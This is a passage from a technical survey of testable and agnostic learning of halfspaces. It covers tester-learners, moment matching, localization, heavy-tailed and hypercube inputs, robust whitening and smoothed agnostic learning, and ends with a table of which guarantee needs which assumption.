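Ordinary regression needs a polynomial p that is close to the best halfspace f on average. A polynomial that is close under the Gaussian may not be close on the sample, even if the sample's low-degree moments match the Gaussian's, because |p − f| is not a polynomial and no finite set of moments determines its mean. The sample could still be concentrated where p approximates f poorly.

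Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, use a pair of polynomials instead. Sandwiching polynomials for f are polynomials l and u of degree k such that l(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(x) at every point x, while the means of l and u under the Gaussian differ by at most a small amount, say ε. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The difference u − l is a polynomial, so its mean is a weighted sum of moments. If the sample's moments match closely enough, the mean of u − l over the sample is at most 2ε.
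2. Since f lies between l and u everywhere, the midpoint (l + u)/2 is never farther from f than (u − l)/2. Its mean absolute error on the sample is therefore at most ε.
3. The usual proof for polynomial regression now applies to the sample, and the classifier's error is at most opt plus a multiple of ε.

The learner never computes l and u, but only needs them to exist. The duality that Kane and colleagues used links the existence of such polynomials to matching moments, and Gollakota and colleagues extend it to moments that match only approximately. The table above therefore also shows how tightly polynomials can sandwich a halfspace.

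Sandwiching increases the degree by a constant factor. By the same calculation, guaranteeing opt + 10% for homogeneous halfspaces requires matching moments up to degree 76, whereas plain regression needed degree 19.

### What the test costs

Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm takes time d^(1/ε⁴), and Gollakota and colleagues reduce this to d^(1/ε²). Learning without a test takes time d^(O(1/ε²)). A tester-learner also solves the ordinary learning problem, so the lower bounds for Gaussian inputs apply to it, and the exponent cannot be much smaller than 1/ε².

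In this notation the test adds almost no overhead, but the notation hides how many examples the test needs, which is far too many for it to be practical as stated. The polynomials have so many coefficients that each moment must be estimated very precisely. At degree 4 with 100 inputs, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's formula gives a tolerance of five billionths, and estimating the mean of x₁⁴ that precisely takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ examples. Their theorem requires much higher degrees.

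The exponent of d also depends on the distribution's tails. If the probability beyond distance t falls like e^(−t^(1+α)), the exponent is about (1/ε)^((1+α)/α), which is 1/ε² for Gaussian-type tails (α = 1) and 1/ε¹¹ for α = 0.1. The theorem does not cover exponential tails (α = 0), which log-concave distributions may have. Klivans and colleagues removed this restriction in their 2025 work on iterative filtering. They gave a tester-learner for any fixed log-concave distribution, and it also works for functions of several halfspaces.

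The filter also makes the test tolerant, meaning that it must accept inputs that are close to the target distribution. Suppose 0.1% of otherwise Gaussian inputs have x₁ = 10. This raises the fourth moment of x₁ from 3 to about 13, so a plain moment test rejects. A tolerant tester discards those points and continues. Tolerance is the more useful requirement for real data, which are never exactly Gaussian.

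### Checking only what localization needs

A learner can reach error O(opt) + ε if the inputs meet a few conditions near the decision boundary it has found, even if the whole distribution doesn't match a Gaussian's high-degree moments. In early 2023, two groups used this to build the first tester-learners that run in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Both handle homogeneous halfspaces and use the labels to locate the boundary.

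*Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) adds tests to localization. In each round, the algorithm selects and stretches inputs as the 2017 learner for affine halfspaces does, checks that their moments match a standard Gaussian's up to a constant degree, and then applies the averaging rule. A constant degree is enough because each round only has to reduce the error by a constant factor. The degree may still be large. The sample-size bound has the form d^(1/η²), where η is an accuracy parameter, so the exponent is 10,000 when η = 1/100.

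The rounds produce a weight vector w at a small angle θ to the target's. When the input distribution is unknown, w can still disagree with the target on many inputs, because the inputs might all lie in the thin wedges between the two boundaries. The algorithm therefore cuts the space into slabs of width θ parallel to the boundary of w. It checks that no slab contains too many inputs and that, within each slab, the variance in every direction perpendicular to w is at most 2.

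An input in the i-th slab from the boundary can be in a wedge only if it lies at least about i from the centre in one particular perpendicular direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a 2/i² fraction of the slab's inputs do. With θ = 0.1 and at most 8% of inputs in each slab, the total over all slabs is at most 26%. This certificate is loose, since the true figure for a Gaussian is 3.2%, but it shrinks in proportion to θ, which is enough for an O(opt) guarantee.

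Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces*, start from gradient descent on a bounded loss. Their proof relies on the probabilities of small rectangles near the boundary. Suppose a rectangle should contain 0.5% of all inputs. A moment test on the whole sample that is accurate to within five percentage points is too coarse to check this. But if the rectangle lies in a band with 1% of the inputs, it should contain half of the band's inputs, and a test on the band alone with the same accuracy can confirm that its share is between 45% and 55%. The learner can count the inputs in the band directly, so the two figures together give an accurate estimate of the rectangle's probability.

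### One test for a whole family

The moment tests compare the data with one particular distribution, so they reject many other distributions that are harmless. For example, inputs uniform over the solid cube with each coordinate between −√3 and √3 are isotropic and log-concave, and localization works on them, but the fourth moment of x₁ is 1.8 instead of the Gaussian value of 3.

Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023), in *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces*, replace the comparison with a one-sided check. The proof requires a constant fraction of the inputs in the band to lie at least a constant distance from the centre in each direction v perpendicular to w. If Z = (v·x)² has mean 1 and Z² has mean at most M, the Paley–Zygmund inequality guarantees that Z exceeds 1/2 with probability at least 1/(4M). For a Gaussian, M = 3 and the bound is 8%, while the true probability is 48%. This argument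 uses no reference distribution, so the tester only has to bound the fourth moment in every direction.

The tester cannot check infinitely many directions one at a time, so it searches for an algebraic proof that covers them all. It uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, to try to write the allowed fourth moment minus the actual one as a sum of squares of polynomials in the direction v. A sum of squares is never negative, so if the tester succeeds, the fourth moment is within the allowed bound in every direction. Such a proof exists whenever the inputs satisfy a Poincaré inequality, the bound on the variance of smooth functions that appears in the KLS conjecture.

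In 2023, this was known for strongly log-concave distributions, those at least as sharply peaked as some Gaussian. For all isotropic log-concave distributions it was still a conjecture, so Gollakota and colleagues' proof that their tester accepts them depended on that conjecture. Song and Zhang's *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* proves the conjecture and so removes the condition. The error guarantee never depended on the conjecture, because it holds for every distribution that the tester accepts.

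Affine halfspaces remain harder. The usual first step is to estimate the mean of y·x, and certifying that this mean points in the right direction seems to require matching moments up to a degree of order 1/G(t), where G is the normal density and t the threshold. At t = 3 that is about 226. *Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean of the positive examples instead. Without noise, this mean lies on the target's positive side whatever the distribution, so when the origin is on the negative side, the segment between them must cross the boundary. As in Zheng's algorithm, closely spaced points on the segment serve as new centres, in this case for the homogeneous tester-learner. The resulting error is of order √opt + ε up to logarithms, and the guarantee holds only for Gaussian inputs. At opt = 1%, √opt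 is 10%. Whether an error of O(opt) is possible is an open question.

### Where testing costs far more than learning

For some classes, such as convex sets, testing the assumption adds a lot of running time. Under Gaussian inputs, an agnostic learner for convex sets takes time of about d^(√d/ε⁴), but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that every tester-learner needs time 2^(Ω(d)).

The proof again uses a stored list, this time of 2^(cd) Gaussian points labeled by coin tosses, where c is a small constant. In high dimension, almost certainly none of the points lies in the convex hull of the others. The convex hull of the positive points then contains no negative point, so it fits the whole list and opt is zero. An algorithm that draws far fewer examples than the square root of the list's length almost never draws the same point twice, so it cannot reliably distinguish the data from Gaussian inputs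 with random labels. It therefore has to accept, but it cannot predict the labels of points it hasn't seen.

The same construction fails for halfspaces, because no halfspace fits coin-toss labels on a long list of points much better than chance. Rademacher complexity measures this fit as the average correlation between coin-toss labels on m random points and the best-fitting classifier in the class. For halfspaces it is of order √(d/m). Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari show that once it falls below ε/5, about m examples are enough for testable learning if computing time is unlimited. If it is still above 5ε at M examples, a tester-learner needs at least about √M examples, a lower limit that does not apply to ordinary learning.

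In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto identify a large fooling distance as what the tester has to rule out. The fooling distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set in a given class, such as the halfspaces. The stored list is as far from the Gaussian as possible by the usual measure, but its fooling distance for halfspaces is almost zero.

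An efficient tester-learner can be used to test this distance efficiently. The test runs it on equal numbers of data points, labelled +, and fresh Gaussian points, labelled −. If some halfspace is 4 percentage points more probable under the data, that halfspace predicts the labels with 48% error, so a tester-learner with ε = 1% must either reject or find a classifier with at most 49% error. If the data are Gaussian, the tester-learner must accept, and its classifier has 50% error.

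### Label queries do not help

Lange and Qiao (2025) proved in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that a learner loses most of the speed-up from label queries when it must also test its assumption. If a tester-learner with queries reaches error opt + ε in time T, an ordinary learner without queries can reach the same error bound in time polynomial in T for the same input distribution.

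The reduction decides whether a set of labels has structure or is noise. In the simplest case, the inputs are uniform on the cube and both labels are equally common. The reduction invents a random label for every point of the cube, answers all queries with these labels, and keeps only the examples whose real label matches the invented one. If the real labels are random, this discards half of the examples at random. The rest are still uniform, so the tester-learner must accept, and its classifier is no better than guessing. If a halfspace determines the real labels, the tester-learner must either reject or output an accurate classifier. The outcome therefore shows which case holds, and the reduction needs only random bits to answer the queries. An algorithm that can distinguish structure from noise in this way can also learn.

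The theorem covers finite domains such as the cube. There, if noisy parity is hard, testable learning of halfspaces still has a growing exponent of d, even when the learner can make queries.

Queries do help with the easier question of whether any halfspace fits the labels. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) allows a tester three answers: yes, no, and "the inputs are not as assumed". A yes or no must be right for every input distribution, and the tester may not give the third answer when the inputs are Gaussian. About d^(2/3) queries suffice, compared with about d when no assumption is available. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is 100 queries instead of 1,000. The companion paper, *Testable Testing* (2026), defines such testers for properties in general.

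Chen and colleagues also found that testers that rely on the Gaussian assumption are fragile. If the inputs are exactly standard Gaussian, a tester that uses only random examples can succeed with about √d of them. If the inputs are Gaussian but their variance may be up to 1% above 1 in some directions, it needs at least order d^(2/3) examples to detect small enough departures from a halfspace.

### Testing the noise and the next data set

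The 2023 algorithms reach error opt + ε under Massart noise, but they test only the inputs, so the guarantee no longer holds if the labels violate the Massart condition. Whether labels are Massart is as untestable as whether inputs are Gaussian, and the remedy is the same. *Testing noise assumptions of learning algorithms*, a 2025 paper by Klivans, Stavropoulos, Vasilyan and a colleague, requires the algorithm to accept whenever the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is Massart, and to achieve error at most opt + ε whenever it accepts, however the labels were generated. The paper gives a fully polynomial algorithm for noise rates bounded below 1/2.

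When the noise rate is exactly 1/2, the task becomes hard, even though learning is trivial because every classifier has 50% error. The algorithm would have to accept labels that are coin tosses. It would also have to reject or learn labels that look like coin tosses but depend on a hidden direction, which some halfspace predicts slightly better than chance. An algorithm that did both would distinguish the two kinds of labels, which is the problem behind the lower bounds for Gaussian inputs.

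A classifier may also face new inputs that differ from the training data. *Testable learning with distribution shift*, by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, gives the learner unlabelled inputs from the new source. The learner must accept if these inputs have the same marginal as the training inputs, and if it accepts, its classifier must have low error on the new source. The slab test illustrates why this is feasible. If training has brought w within a known angle of the target, the learner can run the slab test on the unlabelled new inputs to bound how often w and the target disagree there.

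### What a rejection means

A rejection is evidence that the data lack a property the proof uses. If the tester rejects Gaussian inputs at most 1% of the time, a rejection is statistically significant at the 1% level. It does not show that the best halfspace fits poorly or that the learner would have failed. For example, data drawn uniformly from a solid cube fail a Gaussian moment test, but localization still works on them.

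Knowing which check failed helps in choosing a response. If the mean or covariance is wrong, the data should be centred and whitened, and the test repeated on fresh data. A fourth moment of 1.8 indicates tails lighter than a Gaussian's, which are harmless, so it makes sense to use a tester for the whole log-concave family. A very large fourth moment may come from a few outliers that a tolerant tester would remove. Too many points in a slab around the decision boundary is a more serious problem, because a small error in the weight vector can then change many predicted labels. This failure applies only to that boundary, so the same inputs with different labels might pass.

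Someone who tries several testers in turn has to add up their failure probabilities. If each of five testers certifies a bad classifier at most 1% of the time, the chance that some certificate is false can reach 5%. If every tester rejects, the held-out error is still a valid estimate of how the classifier performs on data from the same source, but some halfspace might do much better.

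## Dropping the assumptions one at a time

The effect of violating an assumption depends on which one it is and on the guarantee required. Sometimes another algorithm does just as well, but in other cases only a slower or less accurate one still works. The evidence that learning itself becomes intractable comes from inputs far from all the standard distributions, such as the lifted inputs in the hardness proofs.

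### Heavier tails

Polynomial regression works with exponential tails, though it takes a long time to run, but it fails with anything heavier. Suppose the density of w·x is at least a constant times e^(−|x|^γ) for some γ below 1. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (Bun and Steinke, 2014) proves that every polynomial, whatever its degree, then approximates the sign function with a mean absolute error above some fixed positive number. The theorem covers γ = 0.99, log-normal distributions and all power laws.

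If a polynomial p approximates the sign function with mean absolute error ε, it must reach 1/2 just to the right of zero and −1/2 just to the left. Otherwise the error would be large on an interval with too much probability. If the density near zero is about 0.5 and ε = 1%, both points lie within 0.08 of zero, so p has a slope of at least 6 somewhere between them. A smaller ε requires a steeper slope, but for these heavy-tailed densities the slope near zero has an upper limit that does not depend on the degree. Roughly, a polynomial of degree k cannot grow too large within a distance of about k^(1/γ) from zero, and its k zeros are too thinly spread over that range to produce a sharp jump.

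*Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2024) shows that one heavy tail is enough if γ is below 1/2. Gaussian data can produce such a tail. If z is standard normal, the lower tail of −z(z−1)(z−2)(z−3)(z−4)(z−5) falls only about as fast as e^(−|x|^(1/3)/2).

These theorems show that one method fails, not that the learning problem is hard. In one dimension, a learner can sort the inputs and try every threshold, which works for any distribution. In higher dimensions, a simple change repairs the method for homogeneous halfspaces when the inputs are rotationally symmetric, as they are under a multivariate t-distribution. Dividing each input by its length doesn't change the label a homogeneous halfspace gives it, and it makes the inputs uniform on the sphere, where regression reaches opt + ε in the usual time. Bun and Steinke left open whether some other set of features would work for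 heavy-tailed inputs in general.

Constant-factor guarantees still hold for inputs with much heavier tails. Balcan and Zhang (2017), *Sample and Computationally Efficient Learning Algorithms under S-Concave Distributions*, show that localization reaches error ε when the rate of adversarial label noise is proportional to ε and the inputs are s-concave, a family that includes some t and Pareto distributions. The constants depend on s and on the dimension, and the family is more restrictive in high dimensions. A t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom in d dimensions has s = −1/(ν + d), so the cut-off s ≥ −1/(2d+3) from the 2020 work on Massart noise requires ν to be at least d + 3. In 100 dimensions, the t-distribution needs at least 103 degrees of freedom, which makes its projections hard to distinguish from Gaussian ones.

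Gradient descent on the sigmoid loss does better here because the proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues assumes only bounds on two-dimensional projections of the input distribution. It reaches error O(opt) + ε when the inputs follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in any dimension. Convex losses do worse, since their error can then be of order opt^(2/3).

Heavy tails also help an adversary who plants inputs. The most extreme 0.1% of inputs contribute about 1.3% of the variance in a given direction under a Gaussian, and 17% under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. A filter has to tolerate that much variance, so planted points that make up 0.1% of the sample can shift the mean by 0.004 standard deviations under the Gaussian and 0.013 under the t-distribution.

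### Inputs that pile up on hyperplanes

The uniform distribution on the cube has light tails but no anti-concentration. Regression still reaches opt + ε with nearly the same exponent as for Gaussian inputs, but band arguments fail because a thin band may contain half of the inputs or none. Many ordinary features also lack anti-concentration. For instance, the count of a rare word is zero for most documents.

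The fully polynomial algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues looks for the part of a halfspace that still behaves as if the inputs were continuous. Take the sign of 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.1(x₃ + … + x₁₀₂). The last hundred terms add up to roughly a standard normal variable, by the central limit theorem. If we see only x₁ and x₂, the label is + with probability about 84% when 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, and about 99.9% when it is 3. In general, every halfspace on the cube is either close to one that uses few coordinates or has a few large weights followed by a tail of comparable small ones. The algorithm handles both cases:

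1. *Find the influential coordinates.* There are k of them, and k does not depend on d.
2. *Learn the large weights.* Treat the tail as Gaussian noise and fit the probability of a positive label as a smooth function of the k coordinates. Since k is small, the sample can be small enough that it probably contains no corrupted label.
3. *Learn the small weights.* Minimize a hinge loss, using the anti-concentration that the tail provides.
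4. *Try the sparse case too.* Use linear programming to find a halfspace on the k coordinates alone, and keep whichever result does better on fresh data.

Step 2 applies the batch trick for arbitrary inputs in k dimensions instead of d. Restricting k in this way also has a drawback, and the resulting error is only a small power of opt.

Earlier algorithms were slower. One from 2008 also achieved error bounded by a power of opt, but took time exponential in a power of 1/ε. A 2014 algorithm reduced that time to 2^(O(log³(1/ε))) by matching the Chow parameters, but its error bound was much weaker. The 2014 paper also proved that no method based on those parameters alone can achieve error bounded by a power of opt. It remains unclear whether a fast algorithm can get within a constant factor of opt on the cube. The noisy-parity argument does not rule this out, because opt is close to 1/2 in its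 examples.

The problem can become hard if the cube's coordinates may depend on each other, since Daniely's hard inputs lie on the cube. Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, write that agnostic learning was known to be possible mainly for product and symmetric distributions, with very few other cases.

### Inputs without rotational symmetry

When inputs are uniform over a solid cube, their distribution is not the same in every direction, and averaging fails to converge to the target even on clean data. Localization still works on these inputs against both label flips and malicious noise, though with worse constants.

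Dropping the symmetry assumption mainly delayed the results. Fully polynomial-time algorithms that learn affine halfspaces to within a constant factor of the optimal error came nine years later for log-concave inputs than for Gaussian ones. Extending Daniely's (1+μ)opt + ε guarantee from uniform inputs on the sphere to log-concave inputs took twelve years.

A 2026 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues improves testable learning of affine halfspaces. The best polynomial-time error guarantee had been about √opt + ε, even for Gaussian inputs. Their tester-learner achieves error opt + ε, up to logarithmic factors, for any single fixed log-concave distribution, and O(opt) + ε if the running time may be slightly more than polynomial in 1/ε.

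The fast proper learners for opt + ε still need Gaussian inputs, because their proofs require independent components.

### Unknown mean and covariance

If the adversary corrupts only labels, the learner can handle an unknown mean and covariance by whitening the inputs. Zheng proves that this works for every full-dimensional log-concave distribution, with bounds that do not depend on how stretched the distribution is. The learner then needs an algorithm for affine halfspaces, unless the mean is known to be zero.

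An adversary can ruin the rescaling by planting inputs. Suppose the genuine inputs are standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, and an adversary replaces 1% of the examples with points at 100v for a unit vector v. These points are about as long as the genuine inputs, but they raise the variance along v from 1 to about 100. Whitening then shrinks the genuine inputs to a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction. Turning a weight vector by 0.1 radians now changes from 0.3% to 30% of the labels, instead of 3.2%.

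A robust covariance estimate repairs most of this damage. Zheng uses one by Kothari and Steurer, which has relative error of order √γ when a small constant fraction γ of the inputs has been replaced arbitrarily. It needs a bound on the fourth moments of the genuine inputs, so some assumption about their tails is still necessary. For log-concave inputs, the fourth moment in any direction is at most 9 times the squared variance, and this has a short algebraic proof that an algorithm can use.

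Zheng needs this estimator even though only the labels are corrupted. When the positive side is small, the learner estimates that side's mean and covariance from the positively labelled examples, so inputs falsely labelled positive affect the estimates exactly as planted points would.

Localization should still work when the covariance is known only to within a constant factor, because its bounds hold, with different constants, whenever the variances lie between two fixed numbers. The sharper filters for Gaussian inputs require a more accurate covariance because they detect small excesses of variance.

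### Inputs that are not log-concave

For homogeneous halfspaces and label noise, the density and tail bounds on two-dimensional projections can replace log-concavity. For example, let x₁ be an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means ±0.9 and standard deviation 0.44, and let the other coordinates be standard normal. The inputs are isotropic but form two clusters, so they are not log-concave. In the plane of x₁ and x₂, the density at the origin is still 0.04, compared with 0.16 for a Gaussian. The proofs for the sigmoid loss therefore apply, with worse constants.

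Moving the means to ±0.99 and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.14 keeps the inputs isotropic, but the density at the origin falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The constant-factor theorem then gives no useful guarantee. A small error also no longer implies a small angle, because the boundary can rotate through the empty space between the clusters.

Regression still works after this change. In *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) reach error opt + ε in time d^(poly(1/ε)) whenever the inputs have Gaussian-type tails and no thin slab has too much probability. Their result requires no lower bound on the density anywhere.

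Learning affine halfspaces relies more heavily on log-concavity. When the positive side is rare, Zheng learns the halfspace from inputs inside a somewhat larger halfspace K, then uses the result on all inputs. Suppose the positive side has probability 0.1%, and a separate cluster with 5% of the inputs lies far outside K. A halfspace could be nearly perfect on K and still cut through that cluster, misclassifying part of it. Log-concavity rules out such clusters, but the conditions on two-dimensional projections do not.

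### A margin instead of a known distribution

A learner also doesn't need a structured marginal if its error is compared with a weaker benchmark. In learning with a margin, the inputs can follow any distribution on the unit ball. The benchmark is the lowest error of any halfspace when correctly classified examples within γ of the boundary also count as mistakes.

As of 2015, according to Daniely, the best polynomial-time algorithms had error within a factor of (1/γ)/log(1/γ) of this benchmark, and matching it up to ε took time (1/ε)^(O(log(1/γ)/γ)). Neither the factor nor the exponent depends on the dimension. Ignoring constants, they are about 4 and 23 for γ = 0.1, and about 22 and 460 for γ = 0.01.

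A margin assumption is not a weaker form of the Gaussian assumption. In 10,000 dimensions, Gaussian inputs have length about 100 and typically lie about 1 away from a hyperplane through the centre. Scaling the inputs to the unit ball reduces that distance to about 0.01. For any such hyperplane, practically every input then lies within a margin of γ = 0.1, so the benchmark error is close to 100%. The margin guarantees are useful when the inputs vary mostly along a few directions and the classes are well separated along them.

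A soft margin only requires that few inputs lie near the boundary. Ji and colleagues cite a result that, under this condition, gradient descent on the logistic loss has error of order √opt for bounded inputs, with an extra logarithmic factor for inputs with exponential tails.

### Competing with a perturbed classifier

Smoothed agnostic learning, which Chandrasekaran, Klivans and their colleagues introduced in the 2024 paper, weakens the benchmark more gradually. It replaces opt with

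opt_σ = the smallest value, over all halfspaces f, of the probability that f(x + σz) ≠ y,

where z is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. The learner sees the original examples, and its classifier is judged on original inputs. Only the competitor has to classify perturbed ones. With σ = 0.1, a halfspace that is right about an input at distance 0.2 from its boundary loses 2.3 percentage points on it, while at distance 0.02 it loses 42.

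The algorithm is still L1 polynomial regression. For a halfspace f with unit weight vector w and threshold t, the average of f(x + σz) over z is 2Φ((w·x − t)/σ) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function. This average is a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a jump, so a polynomial can approximate it even if many inputs lie exactly on the boundary. The proof therefore needs light tails but not anti-concentration. The mean absolute difference between the curve and the labels is exactly 2·opt_σ, and the rest of the usual proof still works.

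Smoothing also explains why the hardness results don't rule out efficient learning against a weaker benchmark. The learner in the 2024 paper is efficient for fixed σ and ε if the inputs lie in the unit ball. Daniely's hard inputs can be scaled to fit in the unit ball, and no efficient learner can predict their labels if his assumption holds. So opt_σ must be close to 1/2 on those inputs, even though opt is tiny. The halfspace that fits the labels depends on differences so fine that a small perturbation destroys them.

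The complexity of smoothed learning is now nearly settled. Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, give the best known exponent of d for inputs with Gaussian-type tails as log(1/ε)/σ², up to logarithmic factors in 1/σ. They prove that SQ algorithms need an exponent of order 1/(σ+ε)² + log(1/ε) even when the inputs are Gaussian, so a fully polynomial algorithm is unlikely for this weaker goal too. With σ = 10% and ε = 1%, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors in 1/σ, the two exponents are about 460 and 87, compared with 10,000 for ordinary agnostic learning.

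When the inputs are anti-concentrated, a smoothed learner also satisfies the ordinary guarantee. If the density of w·x is at most 1, as it is for isotropic log-concave inputs, a perturbation changes a halfspace's label with probability at most 0.8σ. So opt_σ is at most opt + 0.8σ, and setting σ = ε gives an error of at most opt + 1.8ε. For log-concave inputs with Gaussian-type tails, such as the uniform distribution on the solid cube, the exponent is then about 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors, as for Gaussian inputs. The far larger exponent 2^(O(1/ε²)) for general log-concave inputs therefore comes from their exponential tails, not from their lack of symmetry.

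A guarantee for smoothed learning also gives one for learning with a margin. If an example lies on the correct side of the boundary and at least γ away from it, a perturbation with σ = 0.43γ moves it across at most 1% of the time. A smoothed learner with that σ therefore comes within 1% + ε of the margin benchmark.

*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) extends smoothed learning to more input distributions. Carleman's condition limits how fast a distribution's moments can grow. Among densities proportional to e^(−|x|^γ), it holds exactly when γ is at least 1. Bun and Steinke's negative result covers the densities with γ below 1.

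Gaussian perturbations work poorly on the cube. For example, the label of the halfspace sign(x₁ − x₂ + 0.01x₃) depends only on x₃ when x₁ = x₂, which happens half of the time under uniform inputs. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 is much larger than the 0.01x₃ term, and it changes the label about 24% of the time overall. Kou and Meka instead flip each coordinate independently with a small probability. At a flip probability of 1%, this halfspace's label changes only about 1.5% of the time, so it remains a strong competitor. For fixed accuracy and flip probability, their learner runs in polynomial time whenever the inputs on the cube have Gaussian-type tails, even if the coordinates depend on each other.

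An older form of smoothed analysis assumes Gaussian noise in the inputs instead of perturbing the competitor. In *Moment-Matching Polynomials*, Klivans and Meka (2013) argue that real data contain such measurement error, and that this helps explain why support vector machines with polynomial kernels work well. The argument is only qualitative, because for noise at 10% of the inputs' standard deviation and ε = 10%, the theorem's exponent is at least of order 10⁸, which is too large to account for the speed or accuracy of any real system.

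### Which guarantee needs which assumption

| Assumption | Guarantee that needs it | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential or lighter tails | opt + ε by polynomial regression | The method fails at every degree. For homogeneous halfspaces, O(opt) + ε survives power-law tails. |
| No thin slab with high probability | O(opt) + ε by localization or the sigmoid loss | On the uniform cube, regression still reaches opt + ε, but fast algorithms reach only a small power of opt. |
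| Positive density near the centre | O(opt) + ε by the same methods | The proofs fail. Regression still works if tails are light and no thin slab has high probability. |
| Rotational symmetry | Averaging; fast proper learners for opt + ε | Constant-factor guarantees survive for log-concave inputs. |
| Known mean and covariance | Localization; outlier removal | Whitening repairs the loss if inputs are clean. If they are corrupted, the learner needs a robust covariance estimate. |
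| Log-concavity, beyond bounds on plane projections | O(opt) + ε for affine halfspaces | Homogeneous halfspaces keep the guarantee under label noise. For affine ones, Zheng's proof fails. |
| Any restriction on the inputs | Every useful guarantee under agnostic noise, unless opt is about (log d)/d or less | Learning is believed to be hard, unless the benchmark requires a margin or robustness to perturbations. |
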